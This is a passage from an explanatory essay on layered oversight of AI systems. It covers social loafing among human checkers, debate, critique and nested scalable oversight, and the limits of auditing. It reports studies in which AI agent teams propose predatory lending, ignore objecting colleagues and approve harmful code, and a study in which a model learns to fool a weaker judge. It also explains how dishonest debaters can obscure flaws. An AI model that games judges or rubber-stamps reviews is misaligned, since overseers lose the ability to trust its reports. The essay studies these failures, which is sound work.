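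Suppose that a checker working alone misses 10% of failures and that each added checker lowers everyone's reliability by 15 percentage points. Two checkers are then 75% reliable each, so both miss 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.3% of failures. Three are 60% reliable each and together miss 0.4³ = 6.4%. Five checkers together miss more failures than one working alone.

The 15 points are an assumption, and much depends on it. In a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, points out that subtraction eventually makes every guard useless. In Sagan's own example, which starts from guards who are 75% effective, this happens with the sixth guard. Bunn finds it more plausible that each new colleague multiplies everyone's effectiveness by some fraction. Applying his fractions to the checkers gives the last two columns here:

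| Checkers | Nobody loafs | Each colleague subtracts 15 points | Each colleague multiplies reliability by 0.85 | Each colleague multiplies reliability by 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.3% | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 9.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 16.8% | 4.2% | 0.1% |

The second checker helps in every column. Each checker's reliability would have to fall from 90% to about 68% before a pair did no better than one person, assuming their errors are otherwise independent. If their errors were correlated, a smaller drop from loafing would cancel the benefit. The third and fourth checkers are much harder to justify, because they help in only some columns.

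Bunn adds that colleagues sometimes make people more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, but with enough colleagues they might stay and fight. Similarly, a radiologist who distrusts a popular AI tool might speak up only if a colleague distrusts it too. Bunn's main complaint is that nobody had published data on how strong any of these effects are, although mock attacks on real facilities could provide some.

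Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's argument in *How a System Backfires* and found that shirking cancelled part of the benefit of adding guards but did not cause the fall in security. Security fell because a larger force was harder to supervise and let in more people working for the attackers. The simulation also rests on assumed numbers, so it can show what would follow from Sagan's ideas but not how large the effects are.

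In the head-CT example, a second reader would still help if both readers loafed, but each extra bleed found would cost more. Suppose the tool misses six bleeds each month and one radiologist catches 80% of them, leaving 1.2 undetected. A second, equally careful reader would reduce this to 0.24. If knowing about each other lowers both readers' catch rate to 65%, about 0.74 remain undetected. The hospital pays for 922 extra readings of unflagged scans each month either way, so it finds one more bleed for every 960 extra readings if nobody loafs and about one for every 2,000 if both do.

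Sagan also worried that people overcompensate, taking more risks once they have a backup. By his account, child-proof caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. A hospital would overcompensate if it hired second readers and then gave every radiologist more scans per shift.

### Checking after someone else

The partners in Cymek's experiments worked at the same time. In an oversight chain, the second checker usually comes later and can often see what the first one decided.

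*Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarises research showing that people put less effort into shared work when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when their colleague performs well, and when their contribution duplicates someone else's. Someone who rechecks a reliable colleague's work often faces most of these conditions. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first checker made almost no mistakes, the second gradually checked less and missed more defects than people who did the whole job alone.

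*Lean back or lean in?* then replaced the first checker with a robot. Forty-two students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects, and half of them believed a robot had already inspected the boards and marked what it found. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures but missed five defects in the last 80. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

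Both groups spent about the same time searching and looked at about the same area of each board. The researchers suggest that students who followed the robot looked at the defects without properly taking them in. A hospital that monitored its second readers by timing them or recording how much of the scan they opened would not detect this.

Loafing may not be the whole explanation. Students working alone found defects throughout, while those checking after the robot went through 240 pictures before reaching the first defect it had not marked. By then they may have stopped expecting to find any, which is more like the complacency of a single operator than like leaving the work to a partner.

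The students who followed the robot were still useful. The robot missed five of 96 defects, and a student alone missed about a fifth of them. Together they missed fewer than two, assuming the students left the robot's correct marks in place. A second checker who performs worse than they would alone can still greatly improve the result, especially when the first checker's mistakes are visible to people.

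Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. According to the consultancy Human Reliability (2024), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer administration errors or less harm than single checking. This is a weak basis for a routine that takes up so much of nurses' time, although it doesn't show that double-checking fails.

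One possible reason is that "double-checking" covers two different procedures. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that can bias the second, for instance by holding up a syringe and saying "five millilitres, yes?" The second nurse is then likely to look for reasons to agree. A radiologist who sees the AI tool's result before reading the scan is making a primed check, even if they then read the scan carefully.

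Breast screening in Sweden offers a more encouraging result. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. A randomised trial with about 106,000 women compared this with screening in which AI software scored every mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk. Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, 2026) that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, although that difference could be chance. The medical news site ecancer reported that, in interim results, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

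So for most women, a second human reading added less than the software did. The trial changed the sorting and the marking together, so we can't tell which helped, and it didn't measure loafing. The software may miss different cancers than a second radiologist would, and it may have helped that hospitals could save second readings for the mammograms most likely to show cancer. Either would be a reason to ask where a second reader is most useful before assigning one to everything.

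### Teams of AI agents

Language models don't get tired, but a team of them can still do worse than one model working alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve tasks to single AI agents (language models that carry out a task using tools) and to teams in which each agent had a role. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested. The agents had to produce business proposals in ten tasks and software in the other two. In every task, a business goal conflicted with an ethical one.

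With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report that a single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and suggested a programme to improve customers' finances. A team of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that would refinance automatically.

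Dividing up the work caused part of the trouble. Agents assigned only to search the web or project revenue did so without considering the ethics of the whole proposal. When other agents objected by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, agents who reviewed each other's code tended to run the existing tests and approve it. One approved a strategy that maximised misinformation in a news feed, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. Shen and colleagues write that such a reviewer provides "the appearance of oversight without its substance".

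Not every model behaved this way. With Opus 4.5, the ethical gap between teams and single agents nearly closed on the business proposals and one software task, but it was as large as before on the other software task. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap. However, one scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and the other had trouble following the instructions for teamwork.

### One manager and eight coders

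In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) returned to the two software tasks from that study to find out why teams did worse. The main task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work with, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

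The agents' instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Catching 95% of cases means treating at least 27 patients, which raises the average cost to at least $1,445. A program that stays within the budget can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half the cases.

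Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each coder. The coders shared a workspace but could not message each other. The researchers then changed the team in various ways and ran each version about thirty times per model. This table shows how many percentage points more of the sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the basic team did:

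| Model | One agent alone | Team with group chat | Team with written safety specification | Team with safety lead | Team with both lead and specification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 54 | 54 | 79 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 | 7 | 38 | 36 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | −1 | 11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 19 |

The gap between one agent and the basic team was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models. On the other software task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. An organisation therefore can't judge how a model's team will behave on a given task from how well the model behaves alone or in a team on another task.

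Another model read the agents' transcripts to see what had gone wrong. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient records, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing sepsis cases. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents said the problem was another agent's to solve or argued that it didn't need solving, while others finished their module without mentioning it.

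Across all five models, single agents' catch rate was about 24 percentage points higher than the basic teams'. The difference shrank to about four points once Srinivasan and colleagues allowed for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, but doesn't prove it, because the researchers couldn't choose which teams tested their programs. On the news recommender, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and even that could be due to chance.

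Reviews didn't reliably help, whether each coder had its own reviewer, the coders reviewed each other, or the manager reviewed everyone. A likely weakness is that a reviewer approves one module at a time, and eight modules can each do what the manager asked while the whole program sends sick patients home. That can't be the full explanation, because the researchers also told reviewers to test how each module affected the safety of the whole system, and this didn't close the gap either.

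The group chat gave every agent a summary of who was doing what. It helped a lot with Mythos Preview, somewhat with Opus 4.7, and hardly at all with the other three models. Where it helped, teams went back to testing and fixing the program much as a single agent would. A chat lets agents coordinate, but it doesn't ensure that any of them takes responsibility for the safety of the whole program.

The safety lead was one of the eight coders. The manager made it responsible for the safety of the finished program and let it change any coder's files. Two other approaches were unreliable: telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety and could fix problems in any file, and requiring them to report every concern to the manager.

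The written specification seems to have worked differently. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote down what safety required of the whole system. Teams with this document didn't test their programs more often, but they caught more cases, apparently because each coder made more cautious choices in its own module. The lead and the document may have done best overall when combined because they helped in different ways. The combination was again the most reliable on the news recommender, although Opus 4.6 still fell eight points short of a single agent.

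A higher score on the sepsis task doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, since a program that treated every patient would catch every case. With Mythos Preview, the team with a lead and a specification caught 25 points more than a single agent without special instructions, and so presumably cost more to run. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted teams to make about the same trade-off as a single agent, including one told it was responsible for safety, and the combination of a lead and a specification met that standard. They tested only Claude models.

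### What checkers should know about each other

If knowing about a second checker makes people careless, an organisation could try to keep them from knowing. This is feasible for single cases, since a hospital can send some scans to a second reader without telling the first reader which ones, and can hide the first report until the second reader has finished. It makes less sense for whole layers. Radiologists will find out that the hospital has a safety officer, and if the officer doesn't know what the auditor tested, nobody will notice that the audit came before the scanner update.

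Whether knowing about other checkers helps or harms an overseer's work seems to depend on what the overseer knows about them. A safety officer who hears only that an outside firm has audited the tool has a reason to relax. If the officer also hears that the firm tested only images from the old scanner software, they have a reason to check images from the new software, because no one else has. That detail removes one of the conditions for loafing, since the officer's work no longer duplicates the auditor's. None of the experiments tested this comparison directly, so it is an inference from what makes people loaf.

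Overseers who understand the chain also need clear assignments. The agents in the group chat knew who was doing what, but most of the teams still did much worse than those with a safety lead. Telling all twelve radiologists at the hospital to look out for trends is like telling eight coders that each is responsible for safety. The safety lead results suggest making one person responsible for how many bleeds the tool and the radiologists miss together. That person would need the power to get the scanner's update records from the engineers and to restrict the tool. The officer in the scanner example was responsible only for watching the alert rate.

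A single lead has drawbacks. The lead in the sepsis experiment ran on the same model as its colleagues and presumably shared their blind spots, so appointing it addressed diffusion of responsibility but not correlated errors. Other people may also do less once they know someone else is in charge of safety. A lead who can't tell a real bleed from a shadow would also need help from someone who can.

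For ordinary second readings, Cymek's results suggest giving people feedback on their own work. The hospital could base this feedback on the old scans with known bleeds that it slips into the queue. Two a month would give each radiologist 24 results a year, enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from 50%, but not from 70%.

The same planted scans could show whether second readings make the first reader careless. The hospital would mark a random half of its scans for a second reading, let the first readers see the mark, and compare how many planted bleeds they catch in each half. With 288 planted scans a year across the department, a drop in the catch rate from 80% in the unmarked half to 70% in the marked half would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

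## Judging work that the overseer could not do

A safety lead who can't tell a real bleed from a shadow can ask a radiologist. But when an AI system has written ten thousand lines of software or analysed a year of scanner data, there may be nobody at the hospital who could have done the work or has time to repeat it. Scalable oversight means methods that let a weaker overseer judge the work of a more capable AI system, usually with help from other AI systems. Researchers mainly want to use these judgements in training, where an AI can learn to exploit its overseer's mistakes (the problem of informed oversight). The methods can supply much of what an overseer doesn't know, but each leaves something the overseer has to judge alone.

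### Critique, debate and decomposition

Suppose the head-CT tool gives fewer alerts for several months and the safety officer asks an AI system why. The AI system analyses the hospital's data and concludes that alerts fell because fewer elderly patients came in, but the officer can't follow the statistics.

In critique, a second AI system looks for mistakes in the analysis. It might object that the number of patients over eighty didn't fall, and point to the admissions table. The officer can check the table in a minute, but finding the mistake unaided might have taken weeks. The officer still has to know how to check the objection and whether it matters if true. If the critic raises no objection, the analysis may still contain mistakes that the critic missed or didn't report.

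Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. It works like this:

1. Two equally capable AI systems take opposing answers. One argues that fewer elderly patients came in, the other that the scanner update made the tool worse.
2. Over several rounds, each makes its case and attacks the other's.
3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner.
4. In training, the winner earns a reward, so both systems should learn to avoid claims that an opponent can refute.

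The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The officer must recognise when one debater has refuted the other, but no longer has to think of the right objection. Recognising a refutation usually requires some evidence that neither debater controls, such as the admissions table.

Decomposition splits the question into smaller ones, such as whether the number of elderly patients changed, whether the alert rate changed within each age group, and whether anyone changed the equipment. Different people or AI systems can answer each part. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one version, iterated amplification, in which researchers train an AI on hard questions by combining the answers to simpler ones. Each person needs to understand only one part, but someone has to know whether the parts together answer the original question. If nobody thinks to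 ask about the equipment, the conclusion can be wrong even though every answer is correct.

### Judges who had not read the story

Two early experiments with short debates between people did not make judges noticeably more accurate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clear success. Judges chose between two answers to a hard question about a science-fiction story they hadn't read. Two debaters who had read the story each argued for one of the answers. Many of the study's debaters came from New York University's debate team. They could quote short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

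For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who had read the story and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This arrangement, called consultancy, imitates a worst case in which an AI argues equally well for true and false answers and its overseer can't tell which is which.

Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Michael and colleagues estimate that someone who had read the story would agree with the official answer about 92.5% of the time. Judges came within about 8.5 percentage points of that after debates that revealed, on average, only 3.5% of the story.

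When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges choosing the right answer 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less of the story, often repeated itself and was bad at defending wrong answers. This made it a poor debater, but also less likely than a human to mislead the judge as a consultant. Human consultants defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

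Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. They had GPT-4-Turbo write sixteen versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. This table puts the two studies side by side:

| Judges and experts | Judge alone | With one adviser | After a debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
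| Human judges, human experts (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
| Human judges, GPT-4 experts (Michael and colleagues) | About 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| Human judges, AI experts (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges, AI experts (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. This is encouraging, because AI systems will probably become more persuasive whether or not their overseers learn anything more. But Khan and colleagues point out that the result depends on the verified quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell.

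The judge also has to pay attention. Michael and colleagues reviewed the debates in which the judge chose wrongly. In 38% of them, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a mistake that better debaters might avoid.

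### When nothing is hidden

The judges in both experiments could read and reason as well as anyone, and lacked only a text that the debaters could quote to them. An overseer who can't follow a proof has a different problem, because seeing the whole proof doesn't help.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations on nine sets of questions, with AI models as debaters and judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout. When the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, except with the weakest judge. But giving the judge the article worked better than any debate about it.

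Debate helped little or not at all on questions in mathematics, logic and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. GPT-3.5 judged somewhat better after a debate than alone, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and the small model Gemma 7B did better alone. Debate seems to be better at giving a judge missing facts than at making up for a lack of skill.

That was true of the models of 2024, and later work has tried to find out when debate does help a less skilled judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged whether a stronger model had solved a programming or logic problem. A critic, running on the stronger model, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. In three of five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, on a measure that gives equal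 weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, it made no difference.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. For example, a critic might supply an input on which the program gives the wrong answer, and the judge could then trace what the program does with that input. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked solutions much less often when it had a critic, summarising the critic's opinion instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the three successful pairs also had the most capable models.

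In this experiment, one critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing. A hospital using AI to check software could therefore probably spend its money on one good critic and on time to test the objections, instead of on a long debate.

Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a common answer. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from one pair of advisers. Two advisers who share a blind spot would also agree quickly, and weak judges are the least likely to notice the blind spot.

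### Training against a judge

Most experiments on debate use models that are already trained, although its inventors meant it as a way to train them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They withheld the right answers from the judge and used them only for measurement.

In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and was rewarded in proportion to how many of the judge's eight votes it won. Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which was rewarded for the votes that the solution lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for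 a model trained on the true answers, and it didn't fall afterwards.

The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't know when to stop training.

This success depended on a word limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words, and they think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains it. The judge didn't need to solve the problems as well as the model it judged, but somebody needed enough system knowledge about this overseer to design around its weaknesses.

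### Judges who already have an opinion

Real overseers usually have expectations about the work they judge, whereas few people have views about a story they have never read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with differing prior beliefs judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Consultancy also tended to make people more confident, whether they were right or wrong.

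However, beating an adviser who is wrong half the time is a modest achievement. An overseer is more likely to face an AI that they know is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on three-quarters of the questions, which covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban.

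In the first study, 192 people answered 71% of questions correctly after talking to the AI, which was less than the AI scored alone, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Showing them arguments for both sides first didn't clearly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. Those questions matter most for an overseer, because a radiologist who agreed with every result of a tool that is 75% accurate would also score 75% without catching any of its errors.

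The second study gave 106 freelancers about twenty minutes of online research for each of 48 questions. Everyone saw the AI's answer first, and half also received an AI-written list of points to investigate. The list didn't help (73% against 74%). After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Perhaps they took every correct detail they found as support for the conclusion. Ten people who did the research without AI also averaged 73%, and the best two beat all 106 who had seen the AI's answers.

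So extra time and access to evidence don't reliably help someone who starts from the AI's answer, which is another reason for radiologists to read a scan before checking whether the tool flagged it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on 507 people and several AI models. The debates covered scientific developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters ran on Claude Opus 4.5. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

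Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The improvement from debate is real but looks bigger than it is, because the debate group happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. A group of roughly this size (about ninety people) could also score 57.6% by guessing, so the result is too weak to justify a decision like approving a medical device.

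People's confidence was some guide to whether they were right. Those who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time. In the reading experiment of Khan and colleagues, judges with that much confidence were right 94% of the time. The gap is a fair measure of how much the verified quotations helped, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut that of the small model Gemma 3 4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy changed little for most of the other models when Carro and colleagues gave them no prior belief. An organisation that uses a model as a judge would therefore need to test that particular model.

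The best human result, 65.3%, came from combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve results. Among AI judges, discussion could do harm. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern (11.1% and 27.8%). Reviewers of an AI system could guard against losing correct minority verdicts by recording everyone's verdict before they meet to discuss it.

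### Overseers who each see only a part

Decomposition is attractive for large systems because no single person has to understand the whole. The research organisation Ought tested an extreme form of it in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Its researchers wrote short arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step was sound.

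The participants exposed some of the bad arguments by finding a step that made no sense. But they disagreed a great deal about which steps were valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for short arguments. Disagreement is so damaging because the chance of a wrong rejection grows with each step. If each person judges a sound step correctly 90% of the time, and one objection is enough to reject an argument, a sound argument with seven steps survives only 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

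Longer arguments are harder still to judge. Suppose an AI system defends a false conclusion with an argument of a hundred steps, one of which is wrong. If the honest debater knows where the mistake is, the judge needs to check only that step. Even if the honest debater can tell only which half of the argument contains the mistake, then which quarter, and so on, they will reach it within seven rounds. This is how debate is supposed to let a judge settle a question that would take too long to check in full.

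While studying debates between people, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 a way this can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument in which every step looks plausible and neither side knows where the mistake is. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but can't say which half of the argument to examine. If one of a hundred steps is wrong, a judge who checks five at random has a 5% chance of finding it.

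The judge can't reject every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because sound arguments look the same. A more capable judge might not help, since the two debaters already know more than the judge and can't find the flaw either. Elasky and colleagues mention prover-estimator debate, a newer protocol from 2025 that aims to reduce the problem, but the evidence for it is theoretical. For now, a long, plausible argument that draws no specific objection is weaker evidence for its conclusion than it seems.

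Dividing work by expertise avoids some of this. In *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), the task needs several kinds of expertise and each expert has only one. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to say that the problem isn't the heart. Each such statement rules out one answer, and enough of them make it possible to estimate how accurate an AI system is.

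Suppose the AI chooses among K possible diagnoses, and for each patient an expert rules out one of the wrong ones at random. A correct AI never chooses the excluded diagnosis. A mistaken one chooses it once in every K − 1 mistakes, on average. If q is the share of patients for whom the AI chose the excluded diagnosis, then

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q.

With four possible diagnoses and q at 10%, the AI is right about 70% of the time by this estimate, although nobody has established the correct diagnosis for any patient. In this example, the estimate needs nearly four times as many patients to be as precise as one based on known diagnoses.

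The formula also works only if every kind of wrong answer is equally likely to be ruled out. If the hospital has no neurologist, nobody will exclude a neurological diagnosis, and the AI can wrongly give that diagnosis repeatedly without lowering its estimated accuracy. The estimate is also an average, so a reviewer or auditor could learn from it that the AI is wrong about 30% of the time, but a doctor could not learn whether it is wrong about a particular patient.

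### Reviewing the reviewers

People higher up an oversight chain often read other people's assessments instead of the original work. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, proposed that this may be easier than assessing the work directly. For example, a mathematical proof is hard to check, but a critic who has reviewed it has already picked out the steps that matter.

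They tested the idea on 32 graduates, with 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects. Some participants answered the questions. Others read two people's answers, wrote a critique and chose an answer. A further group read two answers and two critiques of them, and then chose. The researchers also worked out how well a simple vote would do if it used the same total amount of human effort:

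| Subject | Answering | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote with equal effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service test | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

The people who judged critiques were the most accurate in every subject, and usually took no longer than those who answered from scratch. But most of that advantage comes from having more people's work to draw on. Compared with a vote that took equal effort, judging critiques improved accuracy by more than two percentage points only in mathematics. In the other subjects, the difference was at most one question out of 64, or 1.6 points.

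Wen and colleagues then had people judge AI-written answers and critiques on questions that were too hard for most of them. On difficult mathematics, participants alone got 43.8% right and the larger of two AI models got 63.3%. People who critiqued that model's answers got 68.8%, and people who judged its critiques got 70.3%. Both groups did better than the AI on questions they could not have answered as well themselves, which is what scalable oversight is meant to achieve. Adding a third level of critique lowered accuracy in three of four tests and raised it in the fourth.

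AI models were much worse at this than people. When Qwen2.5 14B read one right answer and one wrong one, it chose correctly 55.5% of the time, barely better than chance. When both answers were wrong, it reached the right one 1.1% of the time. Newer models are surely better critics, but the second result shows a risk for any reviewer who relies on earlier work. Someone who reads only two mistaken reports will rarely find the truth, so a review of reviews is not an independent check unless the reviewer also examines some of the original cases.

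### Oversight in steps

If a person can't judge a very capable AI system even with these methods, a chain of AI systems might be able to. A trusted model checks a slightly more capable one. If the second model passes, it becomes trusted and checks a third, and so on up to the system that people want to use. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and try to calculate how often it would work.

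They treat each check as a game between an overseer and the system it oversees, and rate both with the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the other system's is E_H, the overseer succeeds with probability

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

If the overseer and the system it oversees have equal ratings, each has a 50% chance of winning. These ratings measure skill in that particular game, so a generally less capable overseer can still have the higher rating if the game favours overseers.

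Every step has to succeed, because a model that passed a check it should have failed can't be trusted to check the next model. The chance that the whole chain works is therefore the product of the chances at each step. An overseer rated 200 points above the system it checks succeeds 76% of the time. Two such steps both succeed only 0.76 × 0.76 = 58% of the time.

Adding steps makes each step easier, because the models at each step are closer in ability, but it also adds chances to fail. As an invented example, suppose an overseer would have a 400-point advantage over an equally capable system, each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating, and the final system is 600 points more capable than the first overseer. With n equal steps, the overseer's advantage at each step is 400 − 600/n.

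| Number of steps | Overseer's advantage at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −200 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 3 | 200 | 76% | 44% |
| 4 | 250 | 81% | 43% |
| 5 | 280 | 83% | 40% |

Three steps are best here, but the chain still fails more often than it works. Engels and colleagues prove that in a game where overseers have no advantage over equally capable systems, a single step is better than dividing the gap between overseer and system into several, however small the single step's chance of success.

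To find realistic ratings, they had many language models play four games called Debate, Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames. They then calculated the best possible chain for a final system 400 points more capable than the first overseer:

| Game | Estimated success of the best chain |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has a far higher success rate than the other games, but a judge would be right 50% of the time in Debate by tossing a coin, while random play almost never wins the others. Success generally falls further as the final system becomes more capable.

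The numbers are rough. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and multiplied the results, although a failure at one step might make failure at the next more or less likely. The games are much simpler than real oversight, and the models were following instructions to act as opponents, not pursuing aims they had acquired in training. The researchers measured general ability using a public ranking based on people's preferences between chatbots, an imperfect measure. The calculation also assumes that skill at each game keeps rising with general ability.

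In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters had no advantage. Recchia and colleagues raise a further doubt about this result. The questions stayed equally hard throughout, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. If so, their success is little evidence of how well judges would do on questions that no judge could answer alone.

### Every step or any one

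A nested chain and a set of backup checks can use equally good overseers and give opposite results. With checks that each succeed 76% of the time, independently of one another, the arithmetic is:

| Number of checks | Nested chain, where all must succeed | Backup checks, where one is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 58% | 94% |
| 3 | 44% | 99% |

An organisation can't just replace a nested chain with backup overseers, because a backup has to be able to check the final system directly, and people would build a nested chain only if nobody they trusted could do that. They could still add backups within the chain. Having two independent overseers instead of one at each of two steps, either of whom could stop a bad model, would raise the chance of success from 58% to 89%. The real gain would be smaller with AI overseers, which are seldom independent because capable models tend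 to make the same mistakes.

If the first check in a nested chain goes wrong, the later ones may all still indicate success, and the final report will look the same as if everything had worked. The person at the end of the chain can't detect the failure by understanding only that report. They would need to know how each earlier model passed its check, and have some results they can verify without relying on any model in the chain, such as programs they can run or patients whose diagnoses were later confirmed.

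## What auditors must see and be able to test

An outside auditor is in a good position to produce results that don't depend on anyone else in the chain, but only if the company or hospital lets them see and test enough. An auditor who receives only a slide presentation can check little more than its arithmetic.

### Auditing a model, a procedure or a claim

An auditor of a model runs the system and measures what it does. For the head-CT tool, this means giving it scans and comparing its alerts with correct readings. The auditor needs system knowledge to choose scans on which the tool might fail, and someone with task knowledge to read them.

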